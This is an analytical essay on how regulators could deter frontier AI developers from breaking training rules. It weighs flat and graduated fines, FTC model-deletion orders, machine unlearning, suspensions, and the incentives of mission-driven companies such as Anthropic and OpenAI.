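A training run takes weeks or months, so a developer can change its mind partway through. It might learn that inspectors are coming, that the model is more dangerous than it expected, or that its engineers have passed the limit by mistake. A flat fine gives a developer that is already over the limit no reason to stop. If Firm A is at twice the limit and faces a $90 billion fine either way, it expects to lose $18.5 billion by stopping and $2.5 billion by finishing the run at ten times the limit.

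A lower fine for the smaller run solves this, and a further reduction for self-reporting gives the firm a reason to come forward. Suppose the fine is $20 billion for the smaller run and $90 billion for the larger one, but a firm that stops at twice the limit and reports itself pays $4.5 billion for certain.

| What Firm A does | Average penalty | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never exceeds the limit | $0 | $0 |
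| Stops at twice the limit and reports it | $4.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Stops at twice the limit and stays silent | $5 billion | −$1 billion |
| Finishes at ten times the limit | $22.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |

Firm A does best by complying, and at each later stage it does better by stopping than by continuing. As with any leniency for self-reporting, the reduced fine has to be between the gain ($4 billion) and the expected penalty for staying silent ($5 billion). The fine should rise as the run continues, so that the firm has a reason to stop today rather than next month.

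Like other leniency, credit for stopping fails when p is low. If p is 10%, Firm A expects to make $11 billion by finishing the run, and credit will not persuade it to stop if the reduced fine still exceeds the gain. Credit also makes it cheaper to start a forbidden run as an experiment and abandon it if the results are poor. Requiring the firm to give up whatever it gained before stopping would make this less tempting.

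Some existing and proposed rules already reward developers for stopping a breach. When the European Commission sets a fine, it must take account of the developer's commitments, which could include a commitment to reduce a risk. Senator Warner's bill with the minimum fine of $100,000 a day would also let a developer avoid the fine by complying late. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, the Attorney General would first have to give notice and allow seven days to comply. A developer could release a model, wait for the notice and comply within the week without paying anything, so the fine would give it a good reason to stop only after the notice arrives.

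## Orders to delete models and surrender profits

Disgorgement is an order to give up the profit from breaking the law. If a company earns $1 million from stolen designs, it has to hand over the $1 million, even if the designs' owner lost much less. The FTC has extended this idea to software with algorithmic disgorgement, which requires a company to delete the models or algorithms it built through unlawful conduct.

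Deletion has several advantages as a sanction for frontier developers. It can penalize Firm B, which has no cash but does have a model. The sanction also grows with the gain, because the model that could win the race is the one a developer would least want to lose. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, adds that the authority doesn't have to value the model, and that a company that only pays a fine can keep using it.

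### The FTC's orders

In 2019 the FTC fined Google $170 million and Facebook $5 billion over their use of personal data, but let both keep the algorithms they had improved with it. The FTC began ordering the deletion of algorithms that November, with Cambridge Analytica, the political consulting firm. Rohit Chopra, who had objected to the Facebook settlement, later called this change an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. Wilf-Townsend lists nine FTC orders after the Cambridge Analytica one with similar wording. The table shows the main ones, along with the Alexa case, which people often count among them.

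| Year | Company | What was unlawful, according to the FTC | What the company had to delete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data | The data, and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after they closed their accounts | The photos, face data used without consent, and models built with users' face data |
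| 2022 | WW (Weight Watchers) and its Kurbo app | Collecting children's health data without their parents' permission | The data, and models built with it |
| 2023 | Ring | Mishandling customers' home videos | The videos, and models built with them unless deletion was technically infeasible |
| 2023 | Edmodo | Collecting pupils' data without their parents' consent and using it for advertising | Models built with the data |
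| 2023 | Amazon (Alexa) | Keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and ignoring requests to delete data | Inactive child accounts and some recordings and location data, but no existing models |
| 2024 | Rite Aid | Using a biased face recognition system that mistook customers for criminals | Customers' photos and videos, and models derived from them |

The other four orders, against Avast, X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, concerned browsing or location data.

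The Everalbum case shows how a violation can be connected to a model. According to EPIC (2021), the company said its photo app would use face recognition only if people turned it on, but it was on by default for everyone outside three US states, and they could not turn it off. Everalbum trained its face recognition software on the photos. Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, said the agency was applying to data the same principle it already applied to money from deceptive sales (Weil, 2021).

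Amazon received a lighter punishment. It paid a $25 million penalty, and FTC officials said that the law did not allow it to keep children's data to train its algorithms. But the order only stopped Amazon from using the data in future, so it could keep the models it had already trained.

These cases provide little evidence of how a successful developer would respond to the threat, because several of the companies had little left to lose. Cambridge Analytica was already in bankruptcy, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. Edmodo had stopped operating in the United States during the investigation, as Willkie notes, and the Justice Department suspended its $6 million penalty because the company couldn't pay. WW paid $1.5 million, but JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms, if any, it would have to delete.

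### Checking that a model is gone

The FTC relied mainly on the companies to report that they had complied. Its *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica gave the company 10 days from when the order took effect to delete everything, and 30 days to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The agency could also inspect and copy the company's records and computer equipment.

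The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum set more detailed terms. The company had 90 days to delete its models and swear that it had done so. It had to submit a compliance report after a year and keep records that would prove compliance. During the order's 20-year term, the FTC could interview willing staff and pose as a customer. Neither order required an outside expert to confirm the deletion.

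A person who lies in a sworn statement can go to prison, and unlike a fine, that threat works even if the company has no money. But a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are files, and searching one computer can't prove that no copy exists. A frontier developer with $20 billion at stake would have a much stronger reason to keep a copy than the maker of a photo app did. Enforcing an order against a frontier developer would probably require inspectors with access to the company's storage and its records of which models are running.

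### The legal basis and *AMG Capital*

No law specifically authorises the FTC to order model deletion. The agency relies on its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices, including section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for a permanent injunction. Nearly all the companies agreed to their orders, and Cambridge Analytica did not oppose the case against it. As of 2025, Wilf-Townsend had found no court decision on whether or when the remedy is appropriate.

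The FTC's power to recover money is narrower than its power to stop unlawful conduct. The agency accused Scott Tucker of deceiving payday loan borrowers, and a court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. As Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021) records, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order because Section 13(b) of the FTC Act covers injunctions about future conduct, not payments for past conduct. Section 13(b) had been the agency's main way to recover money for first-time violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

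The FTC can still recover money for consumers, but under the FTC Act it must first complete its own administrative case and then go to court, which lengthens the enforcement lag. Some other laws allow penalties directly, such as the children's privacy law that WW and Amazon allegedly broke. Wilf-Townsend thinks *AMG Capital* doesn't affect deletion orders, because they involve no payment and prevent future use. If so, the FTC can ask a court straight away to order an unlawful model destroyed, but can't ask the same court for the profits the model has already earned.

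Even then, the FTC could act only against conduct that is unfair or deceptive, or that breaks another law it enforces. That might include lying to the public about safety tests, but it might not include secretly exceeding a training limit unless the developer had promised to respect it. State law can go further. Boone reported that California is asking a court to make OpenAI give up profits.

The FTC has also become less willing to use the remedy. In March 2026 one of its commissioners, Mark Meador, said that people saw deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. The FTC's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, announced the same day, required neither deletion nor payment (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). Disney paid $10 million in a children's privacy case and did not have to delete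 any data. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, on the grounds that it burdened innovation.

### No frontier model so far

No order to delete a frontier model had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Such an order would most likely come under copyright law, which lets courts order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all OpenAI GPT models that include Times articles. Its suit was still pending in November, as part of the combined litigation that the Authors Alliance describes in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books did not require it to delete any models.

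Even if The New York Times wins, the court does not have to order deletion. According to Wilf-Townsend, it would ask whether the newspaper had suffered harm that money can't repair, and would weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. The newspaper could also sell its right to have the models deleted. If OpenAI valued its models more than the newspaper valued their destruction, both would have a strong reason to agree on a payment instead of deletion.

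### Why taking the gain is not enough

Suppose the authority can take Firm A's whole $20 billion gain whenever it punishes the violation. If the probability of a sanction is 25%, Firm A keeps the gain three times in four, so it still expects to make $15 billion. Recovering the gain makes a violation unprofitable only if the firm is certain to be punished.

The law has to add a fine, F. If an order recovers a share k of the gain, the violation stops paying when

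F > g × (1 / p − k)

For Firm A, with k at 100%, the fine must exceed $20 billion × (4 − 1), or $60 billion. Disgorgement adds $20 billion, so the total sanction is still $80 billion. The table shows the further fine needed for other values of p and k.

| Sanction probability | The order recovers the whole gain | It recovers half | It recovers nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $180 billion | $190 billion | $200 billion |
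| 25% | $60 billion | $70 billion | $80 billion |
| 50% | $20 billion | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 90% | $2 billion | $12 billion | $22 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $10 billion | $20 billion |

When the probability of detection (p) is low, better detection reduces the fine needed for deterrence much more than better recovery of profits does. If p is 10%, recovering all the profits reduces that fine by only a tenth, while raising p to 25% reduces it by more than half.

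Courts can't simply order a firm to disgorge four times its profit. A leading summary of American law, which Wilf-Townsend quotes, describes the aim of disgorgement as eliminating the profit while "avoiding, so far as possible, the imposition of a penalty". This limit is fair to the defendant, but it means the firm pays nothing extra to offset the violations that nobody catches.

Unlike an order to surrender profits, an order to delete a model can set a firm back by much more than it gained from the violation. If Firm A loses its best model, it may fall further behind than if it had complied. Gan assumes that each month of head start improves the odds by 8%, which gives a rough idea of how long a delay deletion would have to cause.

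| Delay caused by deletion | Chance of winning afterwards | Loss to Firm A | Further fine needed at p = 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 weeks | 20% | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| 4 months | 17% | $48 billion | $32 billion |
| Just over 7 months | 14% | $80 billion | none |

Deletion could therefore deter Firm A without any fine, but only if rebuilding the model took more than about seven months. If rebuilding took four months, the authority would also have to fine Firm A $32 billion, which is much more realistic than $80 billion but still 21 times the EU's cap for the firm.

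Firm B is harder to deter. It has a 2% chance of winning if it commits the violation, and deletion can at most reduce that chance to zero, which would cost the firm $20 billion. If the probability of the sanction is below 100%, the firm still expects to gain from the violation, and it can't pay the further $60 billion.

### What deletion leaves behind

The seven-month figure assumes that Firm A has to start again, but a developer that loses a model keeps most of what it needs to build another. Its engineers remember which methods worked and which failed. The order against Cambridge Analytica barred the company from receiving any benefit from the data, but a court can't make engineers forget what they learned from experiments. If they spent six months on experiments and four on the final training run, deletion would set the firm back four months, because the results of the experiments would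 still be useful.

The deleted model may also have earned money, but disgorgement normally takes only the net profit from the violation. If the model brought in $10 billion of revenue at a 10% margin, the developer would surrender $1 billion. A developer that spent all the revenue on chips and salaries would have no profit to surrender, but it would still have the chips. It would probably also keep many of its customers if it could offer them another model that works almost as well.

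Deleting a model cancels a firm's lead only by delaying the firm while its rivals catch up. It cannot restore the time those rivals lost, so it has to happen before the race is decided. After a five-year case, the model would be obsolete, and the firm would lose almost nothing by deleting it.

The authority's order would therefore need to cover the newer models that Firm A built with the help of the old one. A developer can train a new model on an old one's answers, giving it much of the old one's ability without training it on the original data. Whether an order covers such a model depends on its wording. Everalbum's order required it to delete models developed "in whole or in part using" its users' face data, which might not cover a second model trained only on the first one's outputs. Cambridge Analytica's order covered any work product that "originated, in whole or in part" from the data,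 which seems to include such a model. The Justice Department's *Stipulated Order* for Alexa was more detailed, and its restriction on future use covered conclusions that software had drawn from the data and products that the data had improved.

But a broad definition is hard to limit. If Firm A's staff had used the unlawful model to write code, everything the firm built with that code would have originated "in part" from the violation. After a year or two, the definition might cover the whole company. A court would have to set a limit, for instance by including only models trained directly on the unlawful model's outputs. A developer that knew the limit could try to keep its products outside it.

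A court order to delete a model can't remove the copies that others hold once its weights have been released. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of Meta's LLaMA, which other people have copied millions of times. Court orders normally bind only the parties to a case, so an order to Meta would leave those copies in use. The developer would also lose less than it seems, because it would keep its name and its influence over the software that others have built on the model. But releasing the weights gives up much of a developer's lead, so a company in a close race has a good reason not to release its best model just to escape an order.

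### Unlearning the data instead

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of particular data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A related method, model editing, changes broader knowledge, such as knowledge of an artist's style. If these methods worked well, a court could order a developer to remove pirated books from a model and let users keep the rest.

Wilf-Townsend judged in 2025 that methods for removing information from a trained model still had significant flaws, because they left some of the information behind and made the model worse at other things. Checking whether the information is gone or the model has only stopped producing it is also hard. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 passages that ChatGPT had memorised word for word from its training data, although ordinary users would rarely have seen them. Testers who only ask a model about the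 removed books could therefore miss what is still there.

Unlearning is attractive because it costs little, but this also makes it a weaker deterrent. Suppose Firm A used pirated data to finish seven weeks sooner, and unlearning the data costs $100 million and takes a week. The firm keeps six of the seven weeks and, if each week is worth about the same, about $17 billion of the gain. So k is only about 15%, and the further fine needed is still $77 billion.

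Unlearning also fits few of the violations that matter most for AI safety. If a training run is illegal because it used too much computation, there is no particular set of data to unlearn. If the developer skipped a safety test, the training data may have been legal. A regulator could still require the firm to remove a dangerous ability that the test would have revealed, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more deadly. This would reduce the danger, but the firm would keep its head start.

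### Users and small violations

Destroying a model also hurts people who did nothing wrong. A hospital may rely on it, or a small company may have built its only product on it. Christina Lee, a law scholar at George Washington University, argues that deletion can burden innocent parties like these while barely hurting the wrongdoer (Frazier and Lee, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). Rite Aid's case illustrates how the wrongdoer can lose little. Its order covered models derived from its customers' photos, but Rite Aid got its face recognition system from another company, so the order may not have covered the system that had misidentified those customers.

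Deletion orders can also be out of proportion to the violation. Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because any unlawful data, however little, means the entire model must be deleted. He estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare make up about 0.000009% of the text that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. If using them had been illegal, the rule would have required OpenAI to destroy the model, and a single 500-word blog post would have been enough too. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten to destroy the company's main asset and demand a large settlement.

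He compares this to a landowner whose building extends onto a neighbour's land. Courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay for the strip if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the mistake was honest. He suggests that courts treat models similarly, asking how much of the model's value came from the violation, whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, whom deletion would hurt, and whether a milder order would work.

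This is a strong objection to deleting a frontier model over a minor breach of data law. Such a rule also fails at marginal deterrence, as a flat fine does, because a developer that has used one pirated book would lose its model anyway and so has no reason not to use a million.

The objection is much weaker when the law forbids the training run itself, because all of the model's value then comes from the violation, and the developer knew how much computation it was using. Deletion easily passes Wilf-Townsend's test in that case. Late registration is at the other extreme, because Firm A would have trained the same model seven weeks later. Deleting the model permanently would be excessive, but taking it out of use for exactly seven weeks would be too little, because the firm escapes detection three times in four. Wilf-Townsend accepts that low odds of detection can justify a penalty greater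 than the harm, as long as the penalty stays related to the harm.

A suspension fits this middle ground better than deletion. The court could order Firm A to stop using the model for seven months. A neutral party would hold the weights and return them if the firm won its appeal. To protect users, the court could let existing customers keep their access while banning the firm from using the model for research or to train its successors. Firm A would lose some of the advantage that matters most in the race, and the hospital would keep its software. Inspectors would have to make sure the firm's own researchers were not using the model as customers.

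## Developers motivated by a mission rather than profit

The leaders of a mission-motivated developer care more about who builds advanced AI, and how, than about profit. They might break a rule because they think the world will be better off if they win. Bentham's first rule covers such people, since it counts any advantage the offender hopes for. A fine takes only money, so it may be the wrong penalty for them. A seven-month suspension would cost Firm A a great deal of money, but its leaders might care more about the lost time.

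### Three beliefs that could justify a violation

Leaders like these may believe that their own victory would be good for the world, that a rival's victory would be a disaster, or that nobody can stop the race. The public evidence is stronger for some of these beliefs than for others.

Developers write most openly about the good they could do. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to try to build "safe and beneficial" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It argued it had to be "on the cutting edge" because advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company's founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident it would go well.

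In its Charter, however, OpenAI promised that if a careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Euronews (2026) noted that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention this. The promise may still stand, because the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use.

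There is less evidence that leaders think a rival's victory would be a disaster. According to an undated text quoted by kouteiheika on the forum Hacker News, Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused labs in front than leave that position to less careful developers. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Both statements express a worry about who wins, without predicting that a particular rival's victory would be a disaster.

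Elon Musk has been the bluntest about the race being unstoppable. In remarks that Friedman quoted in October 2025, he said he had once held back on AI but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". Dario Amodei seems to believe only that one company cannot stop the race alone, and someone with that view could welcome a rule that binds everybody. He wrote in 2026 that transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". He has also called for the whole industry to slow down, which would make little sense if he thought that was impossible.

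Together, the beliefs can make a violation look like a public service. Suppose Firm A's leaders think the chance of disaster is 10% if they win and 20% if a rival wins. Raising their chance of winning by two percentage points then lowers the risk of disaster by 0.2 points, or 1 in 500. Skipping a safety test to gain those two points adds a risk of 1 in 1,000, so by their own estimates, breaking the rule makes the world safer. But each rival can reason the same way about itself, and if they all skip the test, none gains an advantage and the total risk rises.

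### What words and sacrifices reveal about motive

A company that cared only about profit might publish the same mission statement as one that didn't, because mission statements help to recruit staff and reassure regulators. Companies also change them. OpenAI revised its mission statement six times in nine years and eventually dropped the word "safely" (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). Neither including the word nor removing it proves whether OpenAI was careful. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises only to be transparent about when and why its principles change.

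Costly actions are better evidence. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Each owns about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth about $22 billion at the December 4 price, and would keep about $4.4 billion. They might not fulfill the pledge, and someone left with $4.4 billion would not have to go without much. Still, few people who cared mainly about money would promise this.

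The founders are giving up money but keeping control, which is as consistent with wanting power as with pursuing a mission. A regulator does not have to decide between these motives, because either way the leaders would mind a fine less than losing the race, which would take away what they care about most.

### Measuring a penalty in chances of winning

Suppose Firm A's leaders care only about winning, and call the value they put on it B. B could be a number of lives or anything else that matters to them. The violation raises their chance of winning by Δq, and a sanction lowers it by L. They break the rule when

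Δq × B > p × L × B

B appears on both sides, so it cancels. The sanction therefore deters when

L > Δq / p

If the gain is two points and p is 25%, the sanction must lower Firm A's chance of winning by more than eight points, from 22% to below 14%. The same figure applies to a profit-seeking firm facing an order against its model. If p were 10%, the sanction would have to lower the chance by 20 points. As with confiscation, even throwing a firm out of the race would not deter Firm A if p were below about 9%, and it would not deter Firm B unless punishment were certain.

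Most real leaders probably care about both money and the mission. If they value winning at B on top of the money prize, W, the fine has to satisfy

F > Δq × (W + B) / p

| Value of the mission to Firm A's leaders (B) | Fine needed | Loss of winning chance needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | $80 billion | 8 points |
| $1 trillion, as much as the money | $160 billion | 8 points |
| $9 trillion | $800 billion | 8 points |
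| so much that money is irrelevant | no fine is enough | 8 points |

The fines in the table assume that paying them does not affect the race. Threatening Firm A's chance of winning instead has a large advantage, because the regulator does not have to know B, how strongly the firm's leaders feel, which nobody can measure.

The eight-point rule assumes that the leaders dislike all their rivals equally. Suppose instead that they rate their own victory at 1, a careful rival's at 0.8 and a reckless rival's at 0. If the violation takes two points from the reckless rival and the sanction would give points to the careful one, the sanction would have to take 40 points from Firm A to deter it, which is more than Firm A has. If the violation takes two points from the careful rival and the sanction would help the reckless one, a loss of 1.6 points is enough. But officials who also fear the reckless rival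 may then hesitate to impose the sanction, which would lower p.

### Penalties in time, computing power and staff

If Gan's assumption about head starts is right, a ban on training, like deleting a model, would have to set Firm A back by just over seven months to make it lose eight points. If progress is proportional to computing power, Firm A would fall that far behind after losing half its chips for about 14 months, or a third of them for about 21 months.

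Losing staff might be worse for a developer than losing chips, which a rich company can replace. An authority could bar the people responsible for a violation from working on frontier models. This would deter leaders most if they think they personally should be in charge, and less if they trust their colleagues to carry on without them.

A fine also works when money limits the mission. If each extra point of winning chance costs c in computing and salaries, a fine that the firm cannot replace costs it F / c points. The fine therefore deters when

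F > c × Δq / p

For Firm A, the fine needed is eight times c, the cost of its last point. A firm that wants only profit keeps spending until another point costs $10 billion, which is what a point is worth to its owners, so the fine needed is again $80 billion. A mission-motivated firm with plenty of money would spend beyond that, and if its last point cost $50 billion, the fine would have to exceed $400 billion. A mission-motivated firm that ran out of money while points still cost $2 billion would be deterred by any fine above $16 billion, as long as it could pay.

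Even the richest developers may have less money to spare than they appear to. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and would still need more computing power than it had ordered. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) put Anthropic's future leases for computing and infrastructure at $417 billion. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News, so an $80 billion fine would have used up nearly all of the proceeds. The fine would do much less damage if investors were willing to replace the money.

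### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' profits. Directors of an ordinary company may have to accept a very high offer from a buyer they distrust. Law professor Stavros Gadinis gives Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic did not think this legal form was enough because, as its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, the form permits directors to consider the public but gives them no incentive to do so.

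| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the seven or more directors | The trust elects three and nominates a fourth; shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them and can remove them |
| Money attached to that power | None: the trust's and founders' special shares bring no profits | None from the special share, but the Foundation also owns 26% of the company |
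| Other large owners | The seven founders, with about 1.4% each before their gifts, and partners such as Amazon and Google | Microsoft, with about 27%; staff and other investors, with 47% |

The trust's majority, as described in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), is less secure than it sounds. Ortutay reports that appointing or removing the fourth director requires the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy. The founders keep their voting majority until their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

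This structure weakens the equity fine, because issuing new shares cannot dilute the founders' majority. If Firm A had the same arrangement, a court could give 36% of the company to a victims' fund and leave the same people in charge. To change who is in charge, the law would have to transfer votes as well as shares.

OpenAI's terms go further in removing money from the decision. Under its agreement with California, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests. Read literally, this means they should ignore a fine unless paying it would harm the mission, which is the same condition as the win-chance inequality. The agreement also bars them from breaking a safety rule just to make money.

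The Foundation and the company are only partly separate. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the Foundation's directors also joined the company's board at the restructuring in October 2025, with a second due to step back within a year. The shared directors have to switch between thinking like charity trustees and thinking like business directors.

### Whether investors and staff bring the profit motive back

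In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a cap on shareholders' returns kept it from trying to "capture value without bound" and releasing something catastrophically dangerous. Since OpenAI restructured, all its shareholders have held ordinary stock, which rises with the company's value. By its earlier reasoning, OpenAI now has a stronger motive to take risks.

The OpenAI Foundation also has a financial motive. It will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which implies that the company's value would grow from about $500 billion to roughly $5 trillion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation made grants of about $41 million in 2025. An $80 billion fine on OpenAI would cost the Foundation around $21 billion through its 26% stake, or about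 500 times those grants. The Foundation could avoid this loss by selling its shares, since it would still control the board (Bracy, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026).

Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote the founders, but they can refuse to buy more shares. Staff matter even more, because even a leader who doesn't care about money has to keep employees who do. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so the value of the rest still depended on the share price. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

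*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* presents Anthropic's record as evidence of financial influence, describing how the company loosened its commitment to pause dangerous development while its valuation rose. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. But competition also grew over those years, and the original policy let Anthropic revise its commitments if rivals did not match them. A company might have made the same changes without a profit motive if it feared that a careless rival would win the AI race.

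Investors and staff make a developer more sensitive to fines, but they also make winning more attractive. Adding a profit motive to a mission lowers the fine needed to deter a violation only if it replaces some of the leaders' concern for the mission.

### Why a mission could lead to defiance

Legal writers have long treated people who break the law on principle as a special case. In the 1920s, the German jurist Gustav Radbruch called them "offenders of conviction" and wanted the state to confine them without dishonour, because they felt morally bound to commit their offences. Shame does little to deter people who are proud of the offence. In Becker's model, they are just offenders with a large non-monetary gain, so they should still respond to anything that makes success less likely.

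In *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), Dugan, LaFree and Piquero found that government measures against hijacking, including airport screening that makes success less likely, had a significant effect only on hijackers without a terrorist motive. AI developers are much easier to restrain than terrorists because they have offices, suppliers and thousands of employees. The study is mainly a warning that committed people may not weigh the expected penalties and benefits at all.

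A developer would be most likely to defy a rule that it thought dangerous, such as a limit on training that bound careful companies while a foreign rival ignored it. Anthropic has already quarreled with its own government, in a dispute with the Pentagon that was still unresolved in June 2026 and that Axios connected to the company's status as a public benefit corporation. Arguing with a government is legal and sometimes admirable, but a company that is sure of its own judgment may then find it easier to break a rule. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Ortutay that people in Silicon Valley live in "echo chambers" where they really think their work is for the good of humanity.

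### Why a mission could lead to compliance

A mission can also give a developer reasons to obey. It may want what the rule is for. Anthropic has supported transparency laws and chip controls, and Amodei thinks they are too weak. (Chip controls also hold back Chinese rivals, so this support is not pure self-sacrifice.)

Winning by cheating may also be worth less to such a developer, because a company that hopes to guide the world through transformative AI needs governments and the public to trust it. If Firm A's leaders valued a dishonest victory 10% less than an honest one, a 22% chance of winning dishonestly would be worth only as much to them as a 19.8% chance of winning honestly. Complying gives them a 20% chance, so they would comply even without a penalty. Any reduction of more than about 9.1% would have the same effect.

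Employees who joined for the mission may refuse to take part in a violation, or report it. If they raised the probability of a sanction, p, from 25% to 50%, the sanction needed to deter the firm would fall from eight points to four. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain's *November update* argues that how OpenAI uses this structure may matter more than its legal terms.

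A badly designed fine could weaken these motives. As with the late parents in Haifa, people may stop treating something as wrong once it has a price. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports a similar effect in Switzerland. About 51% of the residents surveyed would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, but only 25% would do so when offered compensation. The study looked at payments rather than penalties, and nobody has tested this effect on AI developers. If fines do have this effect, a ban on training would be safer, because a firm cannot pay to continue and the ban is therefore harder to mistake for a price.

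Proof that rivals are complying would also reassure leaders who mainly fear losing to a careless developer, but not leaders who think only they should win.
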